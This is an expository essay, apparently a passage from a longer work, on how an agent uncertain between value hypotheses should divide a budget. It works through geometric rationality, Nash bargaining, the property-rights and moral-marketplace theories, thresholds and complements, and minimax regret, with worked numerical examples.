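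If the bookmaker pays a profit of only 95 cents on each winning dollar, betting on both sides wastes money. Garrabrant would end up with 117 dollars after heads or 78 after tails. So he has the selves bargain using the Nash product, which raises each self's gain to the power of that self's probability and multiplies the results. They agree to bet 17.89 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The heads-self still gets 117 dollars, and the tails-self now gets 82.11.

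Multiplying outcomes in this way, instead of adding them, gives their *geometric expectation*. For the coin at even odds, a bet of 20 dollars has a geometric expectation of 120^0.6 × 80^0.4, or about 102 dollars, compared with 100 dollars for not betting and 0 for betting everything. Garrabrant's series of posts *Geometric Rationality*, which includes this argument, uses its title as the name for a family of methods that tend to maximize the geometric expectation.

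He also offers a test for betting rules, which is whether two bettors make the same net bet as a single bettor with their combined money and average beliefs. A friend of his has 100 dollars and is 90% sure of tails, so by the same reasoning she bets 80 on tails. Their combined net bet is 60 dollars on tails. A third person, Marge, has 200 dollars and thinks each of the others is equally likely to be right, so her credence in tails is 65%. She bets 130 dollars on tails and 70 on heads, which is also a net bet of 60 on tails. Betting everything on the likelier side fails the test, because Marge would bet 200 on tails while the other two would cancel out.

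The same test applies to donors. Suppose two donors have 100 units each and credences of 0.6 and 0.1 in hypothesis A, and compare them with one donor who has 200 units and a credence of 0.35. The table gives the units project A receives.

| Rule | Two donors | One combined donor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the more probable hypothesis | 100 | 0 |
| Best split for square-root utility | 70 | 45 |
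| Proportional split | 70 | 70 |

To pass the test for every pair of donors, a rule must make a project's share rise linearly with its credence. If the rule also gives everything to a hypothesis with a credence of 1 and nothing to one with a credence of 0, it must be the proportional split.

Logarithmic utility doesn't guarantee this property. The two donors give project A 70 units only if each considers just their own gifts. Suppose instead that they care about the *total* each project receives, as they should if the hypotheses concern what happens in the world. The first donor wants project A to have 120 of the 200 units, so he gives it all of his. The second wants it to have only 20, so she gives it nothing. Project A gets 100 units, not 70. The test therefore supports a rule about who controls which money more than any claim about how value grows.

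Part of the rule's appeal depends on finding out who was right. If the coin lands heads, Garrabrant has 120 dollars and his friend has 20, a ratio of 6 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, Marge's odds that he has the right beliefs also become 6 to 1. On the next flip she bets 8 dollars on heads, which again matches their net bet. If nothing ever settles which value hypothesis is right, no money changes hands in this way, and a donor with foolish credences keeps as much influence as a wise one.

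### Fairness in a single allocation

In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant grants that the long-run argument weakens when few rounds remain, but he thinks there is good reason to follow Kelly's rule even for a single bet. So of the two reasons that don't assume logarithmic utility, only fairness could apply when a budget is divided just once between linear hypotheses.

It is hard to say whom the agent would treat unfairly, though. After the coin lands, one of Garrabrant's possible selves is real and has to live on whatever money is left. No one is in that position if hypothesis B is right. The people or animals that project B would have helped lose something in that case, but they exist whichever hypothesis is right, and the utilities on hypothesis B already include their loss. The hypothesis itself could have a claim to 40 units only if a proposition could own money.

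Adding a fairness rule can also count the same thing twice if the utilities are already logarithmic. Suppose each hypothesis has utility ln(1 + x), and the credences are 0.9 and 0.1. Maximizing V gives project A about 91 units. If the agent also treats the hypotheses as bargaining owners, it maximizes the expected logarithm of a logarithm, and project A gets about 85. Garrabrant discusses this double logarithm for money and is unsure whether to endorse it.

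He accepts that his approach conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, he rejects independence because a geometrically rational agent sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its prizes. *On The Independence Axiom* also defends rejecting independence, and argues that an agent that violates it is not necessarily exploitable. The argument draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance and keeps to it as evidence comes in.

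According to a 2024 result, which its author reports in a comment on Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation*, maximizing the geometric expectation of a utility function is equivalent to maximizing the ordinary expectation of its logarithm. On its own, this is just expected utility theory with a different function. Geometric rationality differs because it takes a geometric expectation of ordinary expectations, averaging in the ordinary way within each hypothesis and multiplying across them. The repaired square-root rule, which ranked a coin flip between Alpha and Beta above both Alpha and Beta, has the same structure. Anyone who finds Harsanyi's conditions convincing for value hypotheses therefore has the same reason to reject both rules.

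### The trouble with zero

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with purely logarithmic hypotheses must give something to every hypothesis, however improbable. This does no harm if the budget is perfectly divisible, since a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million gets a millionth of the money. But if the smallest possible grant is 1 unit out of 100, the agent must give that hypothesis 10,000 times its proportional share. If there are more than 100 hypotheses, the agent can't fund them all. Every division then has a V of minus infinity, so the formula can't rank them.

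*Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation* (2024) examines the same problem for uncertainty about facts. Any chance of a zero outcome makes the geometric expectation zero, however good the other outcomes are, which violates continuity. Careful agents give some probability to every disaster, so all their real options would tie at zero. The post suggests choosing the option with the lowest chance of zero and breaking ties by the geometric expectation of the other outcomes, a fix its author calls "a bit hacky".

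The post also describes a choice between two options for the last 1,000 people on Earth. Under the first, there is a 51% chance that everyone survives and a 49% chance that everyone dies, while under the second, a random 500 survive for certain. Each person is more likely to live under the first option, but the geometric expectation of survivors is higher under the second. The author isn't sure that choosing the second is wrong, and he likes that the same rule rules out gambling the Earth on a 51% chance of creating another one. He had hoped to replace expected utility, but concluded that geometric expectation fits only some of his intuitions.

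Logarithmic hypotheses allow a simpler remedy, which is to count the resources that projects usually have already, from other donors or from nature. Suppose each project starts with 10 units, and its utility is ln(x + 10) when the agent adds x. With the agent's 100 units, the total is 120. The agent wants project A to end up with 60% of that, or 72, so it gives A 62 units and B 38. If a hypothesis has a credence below 1/12, or about 8%, its project already has more than its proportional share and gets nothing.

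The size of this floor makes a large difference:

| Units each project already has | Split at credences 0.6 and 0.4 | A hypothesis gets nothing below a credence of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 60.2 / 39.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 62 / 38 | 8% |
| 100 | 80 / 20 | 33% |
| 200 | 100 / 0 | 40% |

With a floor of 200 units, the agent makes the same corner choice as it would with linear hypotheses, although both functions are logarithmic. Garrabrant makes a similar point using the example of someone who wants to maximize the logarithm of the number of paperclips in a vast multiverse. She can change the total only slightly, and the logarithm is nearly linear over that small range, so she should make as many paperclips as she can. But he says this changes if people elsewhere reason as she does, because she is then in effect deciding for all of them.

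For a logarithmic hypothesis, the floor is a fact about the world that the agent can try to measure. When the hypotheses are linear, the fairness argument has no such fact to support it, because the zero of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary. If the agent maximizes the geometric expectation of two linear utilities that run from 0 to 1, it divides the budget 60/40. Adding 2 to every utility leaves the ranking of gambles under each hypothesis unchanged, but the agent now gives all 100 units to project A. If some utilities are negative, as they might be on a hypothesis about suffering, the geometric expectation may not be defined.

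The 2024 post replies that any utility function that is nonlinear in some quantity makes choices depend on how much of that quantity already exists. This is true, but that amount is a matter of fact, whereas an agent applying the fairness rule must first decide what counts as zero utility for each hypothesis. The utility of leaving the hypothesis's project unfunded is a natural candidate, but Garrabrant lists "Where do the zero points come from?" among the flaws his posts had not pointed out.

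## Thresholds, increasing returns and goods that need each other

With logarithmic or square-root utility, the first units a project receives do more good than later ones, so an agent gains by giving something to each project. If returns increase, the first units do the least good, and an agent that funds every project may achieve very little whichever hypothesis is true.

### Increasing returns

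Suppose that in the two-project budget, a project that receives a share x of the money has a utility of x² on its own hypothesis. If project A's share is s, then

V(s) = 0.6s² + 0.4(1 − s)²

| Units for A / B | Utility on A | Utility on B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 / 60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

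The proportional split is worth less than half as much as giving everything to project A, and less even than giving everything to project B, the less probable one. Its expected value is 0.32 lower than that of giving everything to A, compared with 0.08 lower when the hypotheses are linear.

With more hypotheses, splitting can waste a larger fraction of the attainable expected value. The agent in the earlier example had a credence of 0.109 in one hypothesis and 0.099 in each of nine others. Dividing the budget equally, rather than spending it all on the most probable hypothesis, lowers the expected value from 0.109 to 0.1 if utility is linear, but to 0.01 if utility is x².

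*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) lists real sources of increasing returns, such as network effects and spending on earthquake-resistant buildings. Its main example is vaccination, where transmission collapses once coverage passes a critical level, typically 60–70%. The paper describes doses beyond that level as vastly more effective.

The textbook model of an epidemic supports a weaker claim. Suppose each case would infect 2.5 others in an unprotected population and the vaccine always works, so that 60% coverage prevents an outbreak. The first doses then prevent about 1.2 infections each, the last doses before the threshold prevent about 2 each, and doses beyond it prevent none. Half the doses needed for 60% coverage prevent about 44% of the infections, close to the 50% a linear function would give. A donor who split the full amount evenly between a human disease and a livestock disease,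 unsure which mattered, would lose something by splitting, but much less than the x² example suggests.

### Thresholds

Now suppose that each project has a utility of 1 if it gets at least 70 units, and 0 otherwise. With 100 units, the proportional split gives project A 60 units and project B 40, so both fail and V is 0. Giving project A at least 70 units makes V 0.6. But if each project needs only 40 units, the proportional split funds both, and V is 1.

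A larger budget can have the same effect as a lower threshold. The next table keeps the threshold at 70 and changes the budget.

| Budget | Everything to A | Even split | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 140 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 175 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

With 100 units, the agent should fund one project, and with 140 it should fund both. The 140th unit raises the best attainable V by 0.4, although the 69 units before it add nothing. Even with 140 units, the proportional split is a mistake, because it gives project A 14 units more than it needs and leaves project B 14 short. A 40% share is enough for project B only once the agent has 175 units.

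When thresholds differ, the most probable hypothesis may get nothing. Suppose an agent has 100 units to spend and credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in three hypotheses. The first hypothesis's project needs all 100 units, and the other two need 50 each. Funding the other two together has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for funding the first.

An agent rarely knows exactly where a threshold is, and its uncertainty smooths out the jump in expected utility. If a project's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, its chance of success with x units is x/100. Expected utility is then linear, and the agent should still give everything to project A. If each threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 60 units, the best division is 60/40, which has an expected utility of 0.8, since project A is certain to succeed and project B has an even chance.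 Whether the agent should split the budget therefore depends on how much money the projects probably need compared with the budget, not just on whether they have thresholds.

### Where the bad split comes from

An agent that maximizes V with the right utility functions compares 0.28 with 0.6, or 0 with 0.6, and funds project A. An agent would waste the budget by dividing it in this way only if it had left out the shapes of the utility functions or got them wrong.

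The equal-marginal-value rule works only for concave functions. With x², it gives 40 units to project A and 60 to project B, which is the worst possible division. The rule finds a point where V stops changing, which is a maximum if both functions are concave but a minimum if both are convex.

Making small improvements doesn't always lead to the best division. An agent that starts with 50 units for each project and keeps moving money in whichever direction raises V will end up giving everything to project A. If it starts with 30 units for project A, it will move toward project B instead and stop at a V of 0.4. In the threshold case, an agent at 60/40 can't improve V by moving a single unit, since project A needs ten more, so it has to compare divisions that are far apart.

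Another mistake is to choose the shares before looking at what the money will do. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organization that studies well-being, published a defense of a "Property Rights Theory", which gives each moral theory a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. In the main example, J has 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations, so under this rule she should divide her donations 60/40. But the example stipulates that neither theory is "risk loving", so a certain donation is never worse than a gamble with the same average. This rules out a value function of x², under which a coin flip between 0 and 100 units is better than 50 units for certain. It also rules out a threshold of 70 units, because 60 units for certain would be worthless, while a coin flip between 0 and 120 would have some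 value.

The Property Rights Theory can still handle some thresholds, because its imaginary owners can trade with each other. In another of the Happier Lives Institute's examples, Kathleen is choosing both a career and where to donate. Suppose climate research requires her whole working life. The owner who favors future generations has only part of her labor and may not have enough to trade for the rest. In that case, both owners put their hours into software development and donate their earnings to their own causes. Kathleen splits her donations between the causes instead of attempting part of a research career, which would help no one.

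Trade could also help an agent that receives 100 units in each of two years, if each project needs 70 units in a single year. Dividing the money 60/40 each year funds neither project, but both succeed if their owners agree to take turns. With only one year's budget, project A's owner needs ten more units but has nothing useful to offer project B's owner in exchange. Project B's owner might still agree to hand them over, since 40 units are too few to fund project B anyway. An agent that applies the percentages without any bargaining will waste the whole budget.

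Coefficient Giving generally divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximize impact by any single standard. When it first argued for this approach, it assumed that returns diminish and that it could be a transformative funder in several causes at once. Both assumptions are more plausible for a very large funder. If a small foundation used the same percentages to divide money among projects it was starting itself, each project might get too little to work.

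*Averaging actions.* A third way to go wrong is to work out what to do on each hypothesis and then take the average. On hypothesis A, the right amount for project A is 100 units, and on hypothesis B it is 0. Weighted by credence, the average is 60. A post called *statistical foundations for worldview diversification* gives this procedure a statistical justification. It treats the allocation as an estimate and shows that the proportional split minimizes the mean squared error, although the ordinary Bayesian decision in its model is to put everything into one cause. In the two-project budget, the expected squared error of giving x units to project A is

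0.6(100 − x)² + 0.4x²

This is lowest at x = 60. But an agent funds a project to do good, and being numerically close to the ideal allocation may not help. Armstrong's robot is an example of the problem, since the average of the left and right squares is the center square, where neither function gives any reward.

Squared error also assumes diminishing returns. If a project's share of the budget is y, minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing V with a utility of 1 − (1 − y)², or 2y − y². Under this concave function, the last unit of the budget adds almost nothing. If value has that shape, the proportional split is the best division between two hypotheses. If utility is y² or has a threshold of 70, the estimate has a small error but the money does little or no good. The earlier proposal to average the best splits under several models has the same weakness, because averaging two good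 plans can produce a bad one.

A preference for equality need not lead to a wasteful split if the agent accounts for how each person's benefit depends on the size of their share. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) analyzes an AI agent that divides a resource between two people. In a simple version, the agent tries to minimize the sum of 2^(−f) over both people, where f is the number of yes-or-no choices that a person's share makes possible. This favors helping whoever has fewer choices. If the whole resource gives one person ten choices and half gives five, an even split scores 0.06 and giving everything to one person scores 1.001, so the agent divides the resource evenly. If half gives no choices, an even split scores 2, so the agent gives everything to one person, which still scores 1.001.

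### Friendship and fun

So far, we have assumed that money for project B is worthless if hypothesis A is true. But a single hypothesis may value two goods that are each worth little without the other. Armstrong observes that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't equivalent to an ideal universe, nor is one with twice as much fun and no friendship. He takes this as evidence that our preferences aren't linear.

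Diminishing returns explain only part of the loss. Suppose the value of a universe is the square root of its friendship plus the square root of its fun, and it starts with equal amounts of each. Doubling one and removing the other leaves 71% of the original value. The lopsided universe is a failure only if the goods are *complements*, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Left and right shoes are an extreme case.

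Suppose an agent spends a share f of its budget on friendship and the rest on fun. It has these credences:

- 0.45 that only friendship matters, with utility f
- 0.35 that only fun matters, with utility 1 − f
- 0.2 that they matter together, with utility 2√(f(1 − f))

The last function is 0 if either good is missing and reaches 1 when the budget is divided evenly. The expected value across hypotheses is

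V(f) = 0.35 + 0.1f + 0.4√(f(1 − f))

If the agent dropped the joint hypothesis and kept the other two in the same ratio, it would spend everything on friendship. With the joint hypothesis included, the best share for friendship is about 62%. This split is worth 0.606, compared with 0.45 for spending everything on friendship.

The joint hypothesis is the least probable of the three but has a large effect, because the other two nearly cancel out. Moving one percent of the budget from fun to friendship gains 0.0045 on the first hypothesis and loses 0.0035 on the second. Only the net gain of 0.001 pulls the agent away from an even split. The following table varies the credence in the joint hypothesis and keeps the other two in the ratio 9 to 7.

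| Credence in the joint hypothesis | Best share for friendship | V at that share | V if all goes to friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.558 | 0.557 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0.553 | 0.534 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.565 | 0.506 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.606 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.751 | 0.281 |

If friendship and fun were like left and right shoes, with joint utility equal to twice the smaller share, the change would be more sudden. The agent would spend the whole budget on friendship if its credence in the joint hypothesis were below 1/17 (about 6%), and split it evenly between the two if its credence were higher.

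Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Suppose the joint hypothesis is as before, with a credence of 0.2, but the utilities on the other two hypotheses are f² and (1 − f)². The best share for friendship rises from 62% to about 95%. The agent still gives a small share to fun, because the first units of a missing complement are extremely valuable on the joint hypothesis.

### Value as a product of factors

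Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply the idea of complements to the whole future of humanity. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, they suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, perhaps including happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so could a future of diverse, happy drones engineered for their work, because they lack autonomy.

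In the simplest model, a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 2^(−N), or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least 0.24, half the value at the 99.9th percentile.

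One bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. A footnote in Forethought's essay lists six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Raising the five good scores to 1 would bring the product only to 0.03, while raising the bad one from 0.03 to 0.13 would bring it to 0.09.

A compromise that scores 0.7 on each of five factors has a product of 0.17. This is better than about 96% of the random futures, but only 35% as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile. At 0.8 on every factor, the product is 0.33, or 68% as good. For a given average score, the product is highest when all the scores are equal, so balance is desirable. But if value is a product, a balanced future in which everything is fairly good may still lose most of the possible value. If value were the average of the factors, a score of 0.7 on each would be worth 0.7.

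It may also be hard to find an option that scores 0.7 on everything, because people disagree about what deserves a high score. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of settling other star systems. On some environmentalist views, most of the accessible universe should be left as a nature reserve, but on other views that would be an enormous waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is often no safe option that is great on most reasonable moral views. A compromise would have to be good enough on each view in its use of space, its treatment of digital minds, its population size and every other disputed factor.

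The figures depend heavily on the two assumptions about how the factors vary. Independence makes it rare for all five to be high at once. If each future had the same score on all five factors, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13% of futures would be worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile. Some positive correlation seems likely, since a society that reasons carefully about one moral question may do the same with others.

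The uniform distribution makes very low scores as common as very high ones. If each factor instead varied between 0.8 and 1, the five-factor product would average 0.59 and could never fall below 0.33. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the multiplicative model partly with the example of someone whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's well-being may be closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. That is plausible, but a median life usually has a value well above zero, so the example fits factors with a minimum well above zero at least as well as factors that can fall to zero.

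A product can also be a reason *not* to divide a budget between hypotheses. Suppose hypotheses A and B each value the product of five factors, none of which matters on the other hypothesis. If money raises all five factors together, so that each equals its hypothesis's share of the budget, a hypothesis with a share x has a utility of x⁵, which is far more convex than x². At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, splitting the budget proportionally has an expected utility of about 0.05, while giving everything to A has one of 0.6. The result would be different if the hypotheses valued the same factors, because money spent on happiness, for example, would then have value on both.

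## Rules that divide the budget even between linear hypotheses

When both hypotheses in the two-project budget are linear, an agent that maximizes V gives all 100 units to project A. Some philosophers and economists have developed rules under which the agent divides the money anyway. These rules change the formula for V rather than the hypotheses, so their defenders have to answer Harsanyi's argument. However, the rules avoid some problems with the weighted sum.

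### Bargaining between hypotheses

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems, in which several people would all gain from a deal but each prefers a different one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral uncertainty. They imagine a negotiator for each moral theory, whose bargaining power depends on the agent's credence in the theory. The agent should choose the option x that maximizes

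(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

The utilities d₁, …, dₙ make up the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the negotiators fail to agree. Each factor is therefore the gain from the deal under one hypothesis, raised to the power of that hypothesis's credence. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point under every hypothesis.

Suppose both disagreement utilities in the linear budget are 0, the worst available result on each hypothesis. If project A gets a share s, the agent maximizes s^0.6 × (1 − s)^0.4. The logarithm of this product is

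0.6 ln s + 0.4 ln(1 − s)

The product rises with s, project A's share of the budget, as long as 0.6/s is larger than 0.4/(1 − s), so it peaks at s = 0.6. The agent therefore gives 60 units to project A and 40 to project B. Giving everything to A would make the product 0, because the gain under hypothesis B would be 0.

Taking logarithms works for any set of options. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing

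p₁ ln(u₁(x) − d₁) + … + pₙ ln(uₙ(x) − dₙ)

This is the expected logarithm of each hypothesis's expected gain, where each uᵢ(x) already averages over any uncertainty about facts. The curvature that favors a split is now in the rule rather than in the utilities, and it also makes the agent averse to risk across hypotheses. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's pair of acts, with disagreement utilities of 0, act a is worth 1.5 on both hypotheses and has a product of 1.5. Act b is worth 2 on one hypothesis and 1 on the other and has a product of about 1.41, so the agent chooses act a.

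The rule gives James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare, a reason to split his budget in proportion to his credences even if both theories are linear. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this is the right reason, because the rule ranks the split no better than a weighted coin toss that decides which cause gets the whole budget.

A clearer advantage of the Nash rule is that it needs no common scale. Doubling every utility under hypothesis B multiplies the Nash product of every division by 2^0.4, so the best division is still 60/40. This also limits the influence of improbable theories with enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10^19 of them are alive at any time, over a billion for every human. If she maximizes expected value, she devotes almost all her time and money to insects.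 Under the Nash rule, if the theories are linear and the disagreement utilities are 0, a credence of 0.001 in insect sentience would give insects only 0.1% of her budget.

### The choice of a disagreement point

People who bargain over wages or borders can often predict what will happen if talks fail. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no fact about what would happen if they disagreed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the resulting theory satisfactory. In the linear budget, project A's share is

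s = d_A + 0.6(1 − d_A − d_B)

unless this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case the agent makes a corner choice. Each hypothesis keeps its disagreement utility, and the two divide what is left in proportion to their credences.

| Disagreement utilities on A and B | What they could represent | Units for A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | The worst available result on each hypothesis | 60 / 40 |
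| 0.6 and 0.4 | A lottery in which each hypothesis has a chance equal to its credence of deciding everything | 60 / 40 |
| 0 and 0.5 | A default under which half the budget goes to project B and the rest is lost | 30 / 70 |
| −1 and 0 | A default that is harmful on A and neutral on B | 20 / 80 |
| −2 and 0 | A default twice as harmful on A | 0 / 100 |

Hypothesis A does worse in the last two rows because its negotiator would lose more if talks broke down. The rule can even give everything to a very improbable hypothesis. If the credences are 0.99 and 0.01, and the disagreement utilities are −99 and 0, project B gets the whole budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the rule resists fanaticism better than expected value does but doesn't rule it out.

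### Jenny's two choices

The Nash rule's recommendation can also depend on whether an agent considers its decisions separately or together. Jenny, who has equal credence in the two theories, faces one decision about killing and one about charity. If she considers both at once, the rule selects letting two people die instead of killing one, and reducing extinction risk instead of helping the homeless. This compromise is worth 9 on both theories.

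If she applies the rule to each decision separately, she should flip a fair coin both times. Neither decision has a compromise option, and a separate calculation can't reflect that one decision matters far more than the other on each theory. Two coin flips have an expected utility of 0 on both theories. They also give her a one-in-four chance of killing the one and funding the homeless, which is worth −9 on both.

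Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, Jenny could avoid it by choosing a plan for her whole life, but nobody can calculate such a plan. A practical rule should give much the same answer for many reasonable ways of dividing life into decisions. Maximizing expected value does so here, as long as the theories treat the two issues as separable.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected value, the one that sets the theories' scales by the spread of their values over the available options. They thought the strongest reason to resist this conclusion was the rule's behavior with fanatical theories. The abstract of their 2024 article is more cautious and calls it "an open question" which of the two approaches is better.

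### Hypotheses as property owners

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory, which resembles the Property Rights Theory, each moral theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the budget equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives can trade with each other. If they don't reach an agreement, each spends their own share, so the disagreement point is the proportional split.

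Jane, who had 60% credence in a theory favoring deworming and 40% in one favoring soup kitchens, should therefore divide her fortune 60/40 between them. Moving money between the charities would be better on one theory and worse on the other, so the representatives have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this as the commonsense answer and point out that large philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in a similar way.

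The Property Rights Theory, which gave J the same 60/40 split between global health and future generations, comes from Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Lloyd objects that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule produces this split only under special conditions. Suppose J's health theory has a utility of √(x/100) and the other theory is linear. With disagreement utilities of 0, the Nash rule gives global health only 43% of her money. If the disagreement point is a lottery between the theories, global health gets about 50%, because its negotiator dislikes the risk of ending up with nothing and settles for less. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share, and under the Property Rights Theory the split stays at 60/40.

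If the square root represents diminishing value and not a dislike of gambling, though, there is good reason to account for it, because the last units given to global health do less good than the first. The proportional split ignores this difference. An agent that maximized V would give global health 56%.

Plant, a co-author of the marketplace theory, describes another attraction in an earlier essay, *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). On Plant's account, someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that rich people must give away much of their wealth would give roughly 10%, perhaps a little more. Maximizing expected value could require this person to give nearly everything, because so much is at stake on Singer's view.

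### Avoiding waste through contracts

A proportional split can be pointless when the projects cancel each other out, as Jane's fertility and contraception programs did. At equal credences, the representatives would instead sign a contract to fund the mosquito nets, which are worth 3 on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule to choose among contracts. They give each representative equal bargaining power because the credences have already determined how much each one owns.

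At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the disagreement utilities become 2 and −2. Nash's rule gives 12% of the money to the fertility program and 88% to the nets, which yields utilities of about 3.8 and 1.4. The expected value is 2.88, slightly below the 3 that Jane would get by giving everything to the nets, but far above the 0.4 from a proportional split.

Suppose one representative has £1,000 and its opponent has £1. If each moves £1 from opposing programs to a project they both value, both gain, and the richer representative can spend its other £999 as before. It therefore has a reason to compromise, although Plant suggests it might prefer to outspend its opponent.

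Lloyd uses a different rule for choosing contracts, because Nash's rule requires every theory to have a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. He considers only contracts that no theory ranks below the disagreement point and that can't be made better by one theory's ranking without becoming worse by another's. For each contract, he calculates what fraction of the contracts each theory ranks no higher than that one. He then picks the contract whose lowest score across the theories is highest. For example, if three theories rank contracts from best to worst as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z, the lowest score is 1/3 for X and Z and 2/3 for Y, so the rule picks Y. Because the rule needs only rankings, it can include theories that Harsanyi's theorem leaves out.

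Contracts prevent projects from canceling each other out, but the 60/40 split of the linear budget still has an expected value V of 0.52 instead of 0.6. Defenders of the proportional split reply that V assumes a common scale that may not exist. Lloyd, for example, argues that no exchange rate between average and total utilitarianism is plausible in every case. Suppose we equate one unit of average happiness with one unit of total happiness. Increasing the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness would then matter 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view. Valuing average happiness much more would produce the opposite problem when a large increase in population lowers the average only slightly.

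If hypotheses do share a scale, ignoring it can lead to bad choices. Lloyd accepts that, on his theory, moving credence from one hypothesis to another makes no difference if the two are identical except that everything matters a hundred times as much under the second. He avoids the objection by denying that such a comparison makes sense.

Evidence can also have a strange value under this theory. Lloyd assumes that each representative is certain of its own theory, so each expects the evidence to favor it. In the linear budget, a test that identifies the right hypothesis 60% of the time is worth nothing to an agent that maximizes V. But hypothesis A's representative expects the test to raise its average share from 60% to 61.5%, and hypothesis B's expects a rise from 40% to 42.3%. Although these expectations cannot both be right, both representatives would agree to spend up to about 2.5 units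 of the shared budget on the test.

### Choices that cannot be divided

Some decisions can't be divided, such as whether to push someone in front of a trolley. For these, Lloyd gives each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The winning theory determines what the agent does, but the theories can make contracts before the draw. If there are several indivisible grants to award, each has its own lottery, so as the grants become smaller and more numerous, each theory's share of the budget approaches the agent's credence in it.

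Contracts lead to sensible results in many Jackson cases. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the lottery to the flooded mine with 10 giraffes and 20 canaries. At equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Doing nothing is worth more than the lottery on both views, whether we use the figures in their table or the number of survivors, so the representatives agree to do nothing.

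Sometimes, though, no trade is possible. Suppose an agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man called George in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The lottery gives George a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible, but another finds it "wildly unattractive". Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the agent takes the option the lottery is most likely to select, which here is not pushing George.

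The second version has its own problem when the theories can't reach a contract. If an agent has 51% credence that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% credence that it is a terrible wrong, this version implies that the agent should perform the act. Plant notices a similar weakness in lotteries over whether to eat meat, and suggests that theories could trade across decisions. A theory that strongly opposes eating meat might secure a vegetarian meal in exchange for more charity work later. This works only if the agent will face another decision with high enough stakes under the other theory.

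Lloyd works out an example of such a trade. An agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have 100 units to spend later on E or F. A unit of D is worth 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, a unit of F is worth 1 on the first and 10 on the second, and a unit of E is worth 2 on both. If the agent spends half the money as each theory recommends both times, the total is worth 750 on each theory. Under the trade, the agent spends everything on D now and everything on F later, and the total is worth 1,100 on each.

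Trades across time help with the problem of small worlds, but the agent still needs to know which decisions to consider together. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options are the plans it is capable of deciding on now. Jenny can decide on both the killing and the donation at once, so she should choose the compromise. This answer is principled, but it makes the right act depend on how many decisions an agent can consider at once. Someone in Jenny's position who could think about only one decision at a time would have to flip a coin to decide whether to kill a person, or would be free to choose either way.

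### Minimax regret

The *regret* of an option under a hypothesis is how much less utility it yields than the best available option would. The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the linear budget, giving project A a share s has a regret of 1 − s if hypothesis A is right and s if hypothesis B is right. The larger of these is lowest when they are equal, at s = 0.5. Under this rule, the agent should divide its budget evenly even if its credences are 0.99 and 0.01, because the rule does not use credences.

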